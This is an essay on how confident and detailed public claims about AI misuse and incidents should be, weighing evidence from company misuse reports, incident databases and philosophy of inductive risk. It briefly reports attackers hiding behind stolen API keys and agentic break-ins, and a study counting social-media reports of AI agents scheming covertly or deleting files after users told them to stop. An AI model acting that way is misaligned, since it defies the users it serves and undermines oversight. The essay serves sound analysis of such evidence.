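# How specific and how confident public claims about AI misuse and incidents should be

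## What a public claim about AI misuse asserts, and what evidence lies behind it

AI companies, organizations that test AI systems, and government agencies regularly publish statements about harm involving AI. Some describe criminals or spies who used a chatbot or a coding agent in their work. Others describe systems that malfunctioned without anyone misusing them. The evidence is often limited. A false alarm wastes effort and reduces trust, while saying nothing leaves people exposed to harm, so whoever writes such a statement has to decide how much to assert and how firmly.

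AI laboratories such as Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, know the most about how people use their products. Evaluators, inside or outside a company, test AI systems or review what companies claim about them. Public agencies range from cybersecurity centres to road regulators such as California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which requires companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision.

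Their statements come in four kinds. In a misuse report, a company or agency publicly describes people using an AI system to do harm. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system's use or behaviour caused harm or nearly did, and is often written by a journalist or a user with no access to the system's records. A test result describes what a system did under conditions that an evaluator set up, which is far from proof that the system is safe. An overall risk judgement, such as "the risk of catastrophic harm from this model is low", draws on all these kinds of evidence and relies on judgement where evidence is missing.

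Suppose an invented company has found misuse of its model and is considering how to announce it. It could write any of these:

- Vague: "Criminals have used our model in cyberattacks."
- Middling: "This spring a criminal group used our model to write malware for attacks on hospitals in southern Europe."
- Detailed: "Between March and May, three people in Lisbon used 14 accounts to write malware that locked the files of six Spanish hospitals, in a quarter of the time they would have needed without our model."

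A claim is more specific the more it rules out about who did what, how many people were involved, how they did it, and what effect it had. A vague claim fits almost anything a security team might have found. A detailed version that says three people used AI to work faster is false if there was a fourth person, or if the group would have been just as fast without AI. The detailed version is also far more useful to an organization such as a hospital in Seville. But anything that makes it true also makes the vague version true, so the detailed version can never be more probable.

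Likelihood is how probable someone judges a statement to be, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that judgement is. Two investigators might both put the Lisbon claim at 70%, one based on a single anonymous tip and the other after weeks in the records of all 14 accounts. They agree on likelihood but differ in confidence, and the investigator with the tip should expect the next piece of evidence to change their estimate a lot.

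Over-alarm means warning of a danger that doesn't exist or overstating a real one, and under-alarm means failing to warn of a real danger or understating it. The detailed version is over-alarm if the malware never ran in any hospital, and under-alarm if it ran in sixty. It could also be both at once, if it gives too low a number of hospitals and overstates how much of the work the model did.

### From a logged request to uplift

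A misuse report relies on a chain of evidence that starts with text on a company's servers and ends with a claim about what AI changed in the world. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's steps in order: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen safeguards, share. The page adds the condition "where the evidence allows" only to attribution, which means naming the person, group or state behind an act. The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, help show where the evidence is strong and where it is weaker.

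A laboratory starts with the requests that someone typed or a program sent, and the model's replies. Where the model worked as an agent, the record also includes the commands it ran and their results. This evidence is direct, so if the log contains a request for code that steals browser passwords, nobody has to infer that someone asked for it. Choosing which records to examine still takes some judgement, because nobody could read all the traffic. Automated detectors pick out part of it, and partners or outsiders point to more. Anthropic found a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project.

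A company can see which account made each request, but not who was using the account. A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to a model provider. The hacktivist rotated the keys so that the traffic blended with that of their rightful owners, and someone reading the logs carelessly would have blamed customers who were themselves victims. Other users hid behind rotated accounts, foreign phone numbers and third-party services, so the number of accounts may not match the number of people.

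Linking an account to a person usually requires outside information, and Anthropic worded its attributions differently from case to case. It called its attribution of one espionage operation "consistent with public reporting" that tied the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. It described a group of Chinese-speaking operators as "likely residing in Changsha" and identified two of them as undergraduates. It traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, but could not confirm which customers had paid for the content and found no evidence that any government directed the work. Investigators used to treat technical skill as a possible sign of state involvement. Anthropic now considers that sign unreliable because lone operators with AI can run campaigns that once needed a team.

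Investigators have to infer intent from the same text. This is difficult because a firm testing its own defences and an intruder testing someone else's ask for much the same code. Sometimes the user reveals the purpose. In one operation tied to Russian state media, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. That is about as direct as evidence of intent to deceive gets in a log. More often, investigators weigh a pattern of requests and could be wrong about any one of them.

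A laboratory can see more of the effect on victims for some kinds of misuse than for others. Anthropic wrote that its visibility into an influence operation "ends once it's live". To judge reach, it used open-source research, data from other platforms and press reports, and placed each operation on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories that start with content confined to one community on one platform and rise with wider exposure. The fake news network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but reached only Category Two, with little sign of real readers. The Central African operation, which had a radio station to broadcast its material every day, reached Category Four.

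Break-ins leave more evidence in the record, because an agent that runs commands inside a victim's network also returns the results. Anthropic could therefore say that the hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of database dumps. The only evidence for other effects is the attacker's word. Anthropic wrote that criminals "claimed" they could remotely control the charging of electric cars in the homes of an energy company's customers.

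Readers can quickly lose these distinctions. The radio station WDBO reported that the company had blocked "research that could have led to biological weapons". According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, the company's report described researchers who used the models "to develop biological weapons". Unlike WDBO's wording, the Examiner's means that the researchers were trying to develop weapons and, on an ordinary reading, that they had made some progress.

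Uplift is how much more an actor achieved with AI than the same actor would have without it. Anthropic looks for it in speed, scale and depth. It is the hardest claim to support because the logs record only what people did with the model, not how they would have fared against the same targets without it. In one break-in, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The logs show how long the attack took, but the claim that it would have taken much longer without Claude is a judgement, probably a sound one, based on what investigators know of intrusions by other people. Anthropic also noted that none of the operations depended on a technique entirely new to defenders. A firmer estimate would need the same group's earlier work for comparison, or a trial in which similar people attempt similar tasks with and without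 the model.

All of this concerns one company's systems. A laboratory does not see what its users do with a competitor's model or with one that runs on their own computers. One Russian-speaking criminal in the September report stole keys for several AI providers from a single vendor, and the hacktivist had different AI models check one another's findings. Any one laboratory sees only part of such an operation, so the operation looks smaller than it was, and the laboratory cannot work out how much of it AI did in total. The same limit applies to the claim that an operation was "disrupted". A ban ends an account, but the laboratory can only infer that it ended the operation, since the people behind it may have carried on elsewhere.

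The invented hospital sentence illustrates how these uncertainties accumulate. The figures below are also invented. Each is the probability that one assertion is true, given that the assertions above it are true.

| What the detailed sentence asserts | Probability, given the rows above | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone used the model to write file-locking malware | 0.98 | 0.98 |
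| One group ran all 14 accounts | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| The group is three people in Lisbon | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| They meant to attack, and were not testing defences | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| The malware locked files at six Spanish hospitals | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| The work took a quarter of the time it would have taken unaided | 0.50 | 0.28 |

A company that is 98% sure of what it read in its logs would have only a 28% chance of being right if it published the whole sentence. Dropping the clause about time saved would raise that chance to 57%.

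### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic picked its September cases as the most notable and novel it had found, and warned that they "aren't typical misuse". Cases chosen that way can establish that a kind of misuse is possible, but estimating how common it is requires many accounts and a rule for choosing them. Three members of Anthropic's staff had attempted something like this in June.

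*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic investigated and banned more accounts than this, but the paper includes only those with enough detail to match the user's behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. It summarises each account's activity and extracts the techniques, giving 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

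An account entered the study only if Anthropic noticed it, banned it and had a record of it detailed enough to code. An attacker who split a job into harmless-looking pieces might fail to meet any of these conditions. The entry rule also makes it less informative that every observation fitted the catalogue, since a good fit was almost a requirement for inclusion. Simple counts within the sample are still reliable. Guru and colleagues found that 560 of the 832 accounts used Claude to develop malware and only 54 used it for lateral movement, spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

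Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

*score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)*

Threat covers how clear the user's intent is, their technical skill, intelligence signals and any efforts to avoid detection. Vulnerability covers how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the interface is; agentic coding tools and programmatic access score highest. Impact covers actual or potential consequences.

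Traditional risk equations multiply terms such as threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any term makes the whole risk zero. This works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack with a missing ingredient fails. Guru and colleagues added the terms instead, so that a case would still register when one was absent or unclear. They give the example of a novice who, while experimenting with a coding agent, accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The novice intended no harm, but the company would still want to know. Their other example is a criminal who has built working malware but has no known victim. If that criminal scored 30 for threat, 28 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, the sum would be 58 and the product 0.

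The score in Anthropic's study measures how concerning a case is. Because it is a sum, it does not predict whether an attack will succeed, as Anthropic acknowledges. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead models cyber risk as an expected yearly impact, calculated by multiplying the frequency of attacks, their probability of success and the harm per successful attack. In Anthropic's study, an account with twice the score of another does not represent twice the expected damage. "Medium risk" there means something closer to "moderately worrying", but a reader who sees the phrase in a news story could easily take it for a forecast of harm.

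AI systems produced some of the inputs to the score. Claude graded each user's technical sophistication from the prompts and tool use, and Anthropic's safety classifiers supplied part of the impact score. When Guru and colleagues removed the sophistication grade, the six highest-scoring actors kept their order and the old and new rankings of all 832 correlated at 0.96, so the ranking depends little on that grade. This test doesn't show whether actors with higher scores did more damage. The number of techniques an account used was a poor predictor of its score. The suspected state espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 scored the full 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used.

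The study's most quotable result is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second, an increase by a factor of about 1.7. The study interprets this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily, but acknowledges that improved detection may have contributed.

Better detection alone could raise the share of documented accounts rated medium risk or higher, even if misuse itself didn't change. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 riskier accounts misuse the model in each of two half-years. In the first, the company finds and documents 400 of the low-risk accounts and 200 of the riskier ones, so 33% of its sample is medium risk or higher. It then gets better at spotting activity inside victims' networks. In the second, it again finds 400 low-risk accounts but 510 riskier ones,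 and the share rises to 56%.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much detection would have to improve. The odds that an account in the sample was medium risk or higher rose from about 0.50 (0.335/0.665) to about 1.28 (0.561/0.439), a factor of 2.5. Detection could therefore account for the entire rise if Anthropic became two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts relative to milder ones, but that would be a big gain in half a year. A 50% relative improvement is more plausible, and it would lift the share from 33.5% to about 43%, which accounts for nine or ten of the 22.6 percentage points.

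Guru and colleagues cite what the users asked for as evidence of a real change. Observations of account discovery, which usually implies that an intruder is already inside a network, rose by 8.9%, and automated exfiltration of data rose by 6.2%. Capability development, the category that includes malware writing, fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. The median number of techniques per account stayed at 16, which counts against the idea that investigators simply kept fuller notes in the second half. But a detector that got better at noticing intruders inside networks would shift the mix of techniques in the same direction, so these figures are weaker evidence than they look. Running the later detectors over the earlier traffic would be a much better test.

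The headline also presents the finding as growth in the number of actors using AI for cyber operations, but the evidence for it is a percentage, which can rise even when the number falls. The data support a narrower claim, that among banned accounts Anthropic could describe in detail, the share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Better detection may explain part of the rise.

### What incident databases can show

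Outside the laboratories, most of the public record comes from the press, and two collections dominate it. Contributors send news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, where human editors sort them into incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to classify clusters of news articles from a commercial platform. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also held 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to an incident.

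Part of that gap comes from how the collections work. The OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so a story that resurfaces a week later may enter as a new event. Trend pieces and general warnings are also mixed in with the individual cases. In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, so it depends heavily on a few people.

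Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel through which incidents reach such a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and pass the record to someone who will publish it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and meet its definition. Incidents are lost at each stage, and the losses compound. If a chatbot in the United States produces something shocking that goes viral, the incident will very likely appear in the database. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where few people speak English, will probably never appear, however many people it hurts.

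So a raw count mixes three quantities that a reader would want to keep apart. Roughly:

*recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms that someone reports*

Exposure here means the amount of use in which the harm could occur. If the count doubles, the systems may have become more dangerous, people may be using them twice as much, or journalists may have become more interested.

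Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these for conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm and the AI system encouraged it or failed to discourage it. In the AI Incident Database, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Taken at face value, those entries represent two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, because two of the 2025 entries were broad accounts covering many users or many chatbots. The OECD monitor gave eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

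The paper's estimate came from other sources, chiefly figures that OpenAI had published on how often such conversations occur in ChatGPT and how often its models respond badly. Harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while conversations in which the harm could have occurred rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harm per conversation fell by almost half. The estimate is shaky, since it applies one company's figures to the whole industry, and the paper's own model gives only 58.6% weight to the conclusion that use grew while each use became safer. Even so, it shows how a true statement about rising harm can leave a false impression that chatbots are becoming more dangerous to talk to. The method yielded no classification for cyberattacks, because attackers do not declare their activity and failed attacks go unreported.

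California's compulsory collision reports for self-driving cars allow a direct check on press coverage of incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the press-based AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, and the state recorded zero to 22. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123). The paper also used each source separately to assign every month a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

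The database's wider scope explains some of the mismatch, since it also included Teslas under human supervision and a few cars outside California. Even so, the mismatch shows that counts of press reports can be a poor guide to risk. Abraham and colleagues therefore treat incident counts as a noisy signal, one input for experts who also know how widely a system is used. They also give a cautionary example from the AI Incident Database's own blog, where a post in early 2026 called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale and attributed it to a "study".

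Counts of press reports, after allowing for duplicates, give a minimum for the amount of harm, and they can prove that a kind of harm has occurred. Drawing on the OECD's work, Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, values them as an early warning of what is starting to worry the public, but cautions against treating them as a full measure of harm.

Social media fills some gaps in the press record, but anyone can post a faked or embellished screenshot. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for cases of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as an agent deleting files after its user told it to stop. They collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger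 model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of its evidence.

The researchers told the second model to be sceptical. It could give a claim with no transcript or screenshot a score of at most 2, and when in doubt between scheming and an ordinary error, it had to assume an error. A post counted only if it scored 5, which required clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation that was more plausible than a mundane one. Only 895 posts passed, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents. On a test set of 52 posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.77 against 0.70). This agreement is reassuring about the consistency of the scoring but doesn't show that the screenshots were real, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some fakes may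 remain.

The total depends heavily on the minimum score for inclusion. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a grade that allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. A minimum of 6 would have left 182 incidents.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7. More discussion of scheming is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. The researchers list other possible explanations. Several widely used agents came out during those months, so more people were giving AI systems access to files and accounts, and users may also have become better at documenting what went wrong. The researchers have no count of the interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not, so they cannot tell from these figures whether models became more inclined to scheme.

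## When evidence is strong enough to assert a claim

Rereading the posts about scheming could not have shown whether the minimum score for an incident should be 5 or 6. A lower minimum admits more false reports and a higher one excludes more true ones, so whoever sets it has to decide which mistake is worse. Philosophers use the term *inductive risk* for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. They disagree about whether the people who gather the evidence should also weigh the two mistakes. A company faces the same problem when it chooses an *evidential threshold*, the probability a claim must reach before the company asserts it.

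### Rudner's argument and its critics

The classic statement of the problem comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
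4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, in their work as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compared two hypotheses from quality control, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People would want to be much surer about the drug. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone there had consciously considered the question.

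Others had already pointed out that scientists have values, since they choose their topics and are only human. Rudner found this argument too weak, because a scientist could still try to keep those values out when weighing evidence. His own argument applies even to a scientist with no biases, who would still need to know how bad a mistake would be before accepting a hypothesis.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis and leave each user to decide whether to act on it, rather than accept or reject it themselves. Suppose that tests on a sample give a definite probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The probability might be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children,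 so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the batch will make the wrong decision for one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't solve this, because the vet then loses a vaccine that was good enough.

Readers of a misuse report may need different levels of evidence. A hospital's IT manager, a prosecutor and a legislator may all read the same paragraph, and the IT manager may want to act on a claim that has only a 10% chance of being true, while the prosecutor would rightly ignore it.

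Rudner had objected to this proposal three years before Jeffrey made it. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, and that accepting this hypothesis requires a value judgement, as accepting any other does. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than other hypotheses, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view.

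The objection's practical importance depends on the thresholds at which readers would act. If a company publishes 70% when its evidence supports 60%, the error makes no difference to a hospital that would act at 10% or a prosecutor who would wait for 95%. It matters only to readers whose thresholds lie between 60% and 70%. So if the company has a reasonable basis for its number, publishing a probability reduces the value judgement without removing it. Jeffrey's proposal helps much less when an analyst can't tell 40% from 90%.

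In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas (2007) revived the argument by looking at choices scientists make long before they reach a final probability. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and classified slides of their livers as cancerous or not. Over the next 14 years, three other teams re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. An industry-sponsored re-evaluation in the 1990s helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Even the "raw data" depended on how researchers classified doubtful slides, and they risked lax regulation if they called a slide healthy and needless regulation if they called it cancerous.

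An analyst who has to label an ambiguous request as an attack or a test of defences is in much the same position. A company's estimate of how likely it is that a group meant harm may depend on hundreds of such labels. In principle, the analysts could carry the uncertainty in each label through to the final estimate, but Douglas doubts that scientists can always do this. For example, epidemiologists rely on death certificates that are known to be unreliable for some rare cancers, but nobody knows the error rates well.

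Douglas also argues that scientists should consider the foreseeable harm from their mistakes, just as people who drive recklessly are responsible for harm they didn't intend. Scientists would be exempt only if truth mattered more than every other good or if someone else could consider the harm for them. Society limits experiments on human subjects, so it doesn't put truth above everything else. Douglas thinks that giving the job to outsiders would have more drawbacks than benefits. For a misuse report, outsiders would also need access to the company's records.

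The person making the judgement may not know that it involves values. *The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus, 2021) describes a hospital technician who follows standard procedures without knowing what trade-offs went into them. Those trade-offs reflect the values of the institution, or of people who set the procedure years ago, and they can persist after circumstances change. An analyst who uses an automated detector with a fixed cutoff is in a similar position. If the engineers chose that cutoff to keep the number of alerts manageable, it may be a poor guide to what the company should say in public.

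Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) disagree, arguing in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that scientific standards of evidence are not arbitrary and can be set without social values. A theory has to survive many kinds of test that rule out other explanations, so a single statistical test can't establish it. They expect scientific disagreements to fade as evidence accumulates, and warn that bringing in social values could settle them too early. They also distinguish having enough evidence for a scientific conclusion from having enough for a practical decision.

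This is a reasonable defence of how a theory gets into a textbook, but it is less useful to a company that finds an attack in progress and has a few days to decide what to say. Publishing is also a practical decision, whatever one thinks about belief. Brown argues in *For Values in Science* that a scientist's public assertion is an action, so it is open to the same practical reasoning as other actions.

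### Where the threshold falls

Jeffrey's rule for rational choice is to pick the action with the best expected result, and it gives a simple formula for the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *F* the cost of asserting it if it is false, and *M* the cost of staying silent if it is true. Then:

*expected cost of asserting = (1 − p) × F*

*expected cost of silence = p × M*

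Asserting is better when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

*p > F / (F + M)*

If a false assertion and wrongful silence are equally bad, the threshold for asserting a claim is a probability of 0.5. If a false assertion is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. The threshold depends only on this ratio, which helps because few people could put a number on the harm of a false accusation, but many could say whether it is twice or twenty times as bad as a missed warning.

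The same evidence can meet the threshold for one claim but not for another. In the invented hospital case, the company was 71% sure that three people in Lisbon were behind the malware, and at least 57% sure that malware had hit the six hospitals. Suppose a needless warning to hospitals does 1 unit of harm, mostly in wasted staff time, and a missed warning does 9. The threshold for a general warning is then 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. Naming three innocent people might do 19 units of harm, while failing to name three guilty ones might do only 1 if hospitals can protect themselves without the names. The threshold for naming them is then 19/(19 + 1), or 0.95. The company should therefore warn the hospitals and leave out the names.

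*F* and *M* each compare the consequences of speaking with those of staying silent. *M* is how much worse silence would be than speaking if the claim were true, not how bad it would be for the claim to be true. Magnus insists on this distinction. It would be terrible if a model had helped someone shut down a hospital, but that is no evidence about whether it did. *F* and *M* should affect only the threshold, never the estimate of *p*. An analyst who raises *p* from 60% to 80% because patients' lives are at stake counts that risk twice, since *M* already accounts for it.

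The formula also doesn't account for confidence. It gives the same result for both investigators who put the Lisbon claim at 70%, but the one with only a tip has more to gain from another day's work, which could well move the estimate across the threshold. That is a good reason to wait if waiting would do little harm.

### Hedging as a third option

Jeffrey noted that someone betting on whether the ice will hold can choose how much to stake, but a skater can't fall in only part of the way. A company can do something in between by publishing a hedged statement, such as "We suspect that this group attacked hospitals, but we haven't confirmed it." The losses below are invented.

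| What the company does | Loss if the claim is true | Loss if it is false | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts it flatly | 0 | 8 | 8 − 8p |
| Hedges | 1 | 2 | 2 − p |
| Stays silent | 6 | 0 | 6p |

Hedging does a little harm when the claim is true, because some readers will ignore it, and a little when the claim is false, because some will take it as fact. Silence is best when *p*, the probability that the claim is true, is below 2/7 (about 0.29), hedging is best between 2/7 and 6/7 (about 0.86), and flat assertion is best above that. If hedging were not an option, the company would switch from silence to flat assertion at 8/14 (about 0.57). At 0.7 it would then assert the claim flatly, with an expected loss of 2.4, compared with 1.3 for hedging.

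Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that hedging can remove the need for value judgements altogether. In his view, scientists face Rudner's problem only if they have to choose between plain statements such as "dioxin causes cancer" and "dioxin doesn't cause cancer". They can always weaken a statement until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt, by saying that something is possible, giving a range, or saying what follows if one accepts a certain error rate. A statement hedged in this way can be as secure as "plutonium is toxic", which policymakers accept without worrying that it might be false.

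Betz models his approach on the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the lowest, scientists hardly understand a process and should say so. In the next five, they know the direction of a change, its order of magnitude, a range, a probability, and finally a full probability distribution. Betz suggests that experts who can't agree on a range give an order of magnitude instead. A company unsure whether a fake news site had 2,000 or 9,000 real readers could likewise write "thousands".

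The invented losses provide a test of Betz's claim. If readers mostly ignore hedged warnings, so that the loss from hedging when the claim is true is 4 instead of 1, hedging is best only when the probability of the claim is between 0.5 and 0.6. If the loss rises above 4.5, hedging is never best. The evidence and wording are the same in each case, and the hedge may be accurate, but whether the company should use it still depends on how much harm would follow if hospitals ignored it.

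Brown describes a trade-off between certainty and informativeness. "It is possible that criminals have used our model" is almost certain to be true, but a hospital can't do much with it. How much information to give up for extra certainty is a value judgement that depends on what readers need. Brown also draws on a principle that experts shouldn't withhold technical judgements that decision-makers can't make for themselves. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele (2012) similarly concludes that science advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, and doesn't limit this conclusion to one form of report.

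Douglas had anticipated the appeal to hedging. She argued that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough takes another value judgement. Betz replies that this is true of some hedges but not all, because a full admission of ignorance carries no practically important risk of error. I think he is right, but his point is narrower than the one his critics care about. He acknowledges that his argument shows only that scientists can weaken their claims this far, and that any harm from value-free advice would be a separate reason not to give it. Someone still has to decide whether to publish the admission of ignorance or a riskier statement that would help more people.

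Betz's advice is still useful for choices made early in an investigation. The researchers who counted scheming incidents can report a total for each minimum score, so readers can pick the figure that suits their tolerance for false reports. A company could likewise report two totals, one that counts ambiguous requests as attacks and one that doesn't. This works for two or three important choices, but no reader could follow hundreds of them.

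When a company can't put even a rough probability on a claim, it can use the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss. In the original table, the worst case is 8 for flat assertion, 6 for silence and 2 for the hedge, so the rule picks the hedge. Jeffrey thought minimax too pessimistic for general use because it treats nature as a hostile opponent, but he allowed that extreme caution might sometimes be wise. The rule would pick the hedge from this table even if the company were 99% sure of the claim, so it makes sense only when the evidence doesn't support an estimate.

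### One standard for every reader

Experts who set evidence thresholds by their own values partly decide for their readers. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, describes the worry that this limits other people's choices without their consent. Readers also have trouble interpreting the experts' claims. Boulicault and Schroeder (2021), in *Public Trust in Science*, imagine a scientist who announces that an insecticide harms wild bees after becoming 90% sure of it. A reader who worries more about lost crops might want near-certainty. That reader could have good reason not to rely on the announcement, even while accepting that the scientist knows far more about bees.

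The philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists should use one fixed, high standard of evidence whenever they address the public. He develops the argument in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2015), using research on neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides. As Boulicault and Schroeder explain it, scientists speaking in public don't know who will rely on their words, so they can't adjust the standard to suit each reader. Few readers have the time or expertise to find out what standard a particular scientist used. If the standard is always high, they don't need to, because any claim that meets it will satisfy almost everyone.

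A high standard of evidence may require scientists to keep quiet about things people would want to know. A 70% chance that a substance is a serious carcinogen is plenty of reason to avoid it, but falls well short of such a standard. John acknowledges the problem and suggests that scientists could share less certain findings through private or unofficial channels. Boulicault and Schroeder worry that people would confuse the official and unofficial statements.

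Private warnings may work better for cyberattacks than for carcinogens. A company that finds a hospital's data in its logs knows whom to warn, and can share a suspicion it thinks is 30% likely to be right without making it public. But a private warning doesn't help hospitals the attackers haven't reached yet, or the public when a propaganda campaign is aimed at everyone.

Schroeder proposes instead to base thresholds on democratic values, which the public would arrive at through fair political procedures. The threshold could then be low for claims about carcinogens and high for claims about whether green tea stains teeth. Readers who would have preferred a different threshold might still accept the result, much as they accept a law they voted against. But someone has to decide which public counts, which is hard when a finding matters in many countries. They also have to find out what that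 public values, and Schroeder suggests methods such as deliberative polling, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue before giving its views. These methods take time and money, and a company dealing with an attack would need to have the results already.

Boulicault and Schroeder point out that under John's proposal, readers can easily learn how sure the scientists were, but not whether the public would have wanted more or less certainty. They add that under Schroeder's, readers know that the threshold reflects public values but may struggle to find out what it was.

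They tentatively recommend a mixture. Findings with little practical importance, such as a new moon of Jupiter, would have to meet a high fixed standard, while democratic values would determine the standard for findings about lethal toxins. For cases in between, it is more important that scientists all use the same approach than which one they use. Applied to misuse reports, this would mean that warnings about attacks on hospitals had to meet a publicly agreed threshold. The company could wait until it was nearly certain before reporting an attacker's choice of programming language.

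### When the speaker bears few of the costs

The formula gives the right threshold for society only if *F* and *M* include the harm to everyone. A company that publishes a false accusation or withholds a true warning suffers only part of the resulting harm. John uses the term "epistemic risk misalignment" in *Epistemic risk paternalism* for cases in which scientists weigh the risks of being wrong using values that their audiences don't share. A company's financial interests can create the same kind of misalignment.

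Bearing only a small share of the losses doesn't by itself change the threshold for asserting a claim. If the full losses are 8 for a false assertion and 6 for wrongful silence, the threshold is 0.57. A company that bears 5% of each has losses of 0.4 and 0.3, which give the same threshold, but it has less reason to spend money on finding out whether the claim is true.

The threshold shifts when the shares differ. If the company bears 5% of the harm from a false assertion and half the harm from silence, its own threshold falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 3), or about 0.12. This could happen when it accuses a foreign hacking group that is unlikely to sue, and gains a reputation for vigilance by speaking. If the shares are reversed, the threshold rises to 4/(4 + 0.3), or about 0.93. This is more likely when the claim concerns a failure in the company's own product and the people harmed by silence are strangers.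 If a true statement would hurt the company more than silence would, no probability is high enough to make speaking worthwhile for it.

Rudner and Douglas would tell the company to weigh the consequences for everyone. That is the right advice, but an outsider can't easily check whether the company has followed it. Under Jeffrey's approach, the company would not set the final threshold, but it would still choose which claims to investigate and how to label doubtful evidence. Betz's hedges protect a company from being wrong, so a company that loses little by being unhelpful may hedge too much.

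John's high standard protects well against reckless accusations. It is much less suitable for a company's own failures, because it gives the company a respectable reason to say nothing. Schroeder's approach fits those failures better, since it lets people who bear more of the consequences set the threshold. California's rule that companies testing self-driving cars must report every collision works a little like this, because the companies don't decide whether a collision is serious enough to mention.

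### Speaking and taking precautions

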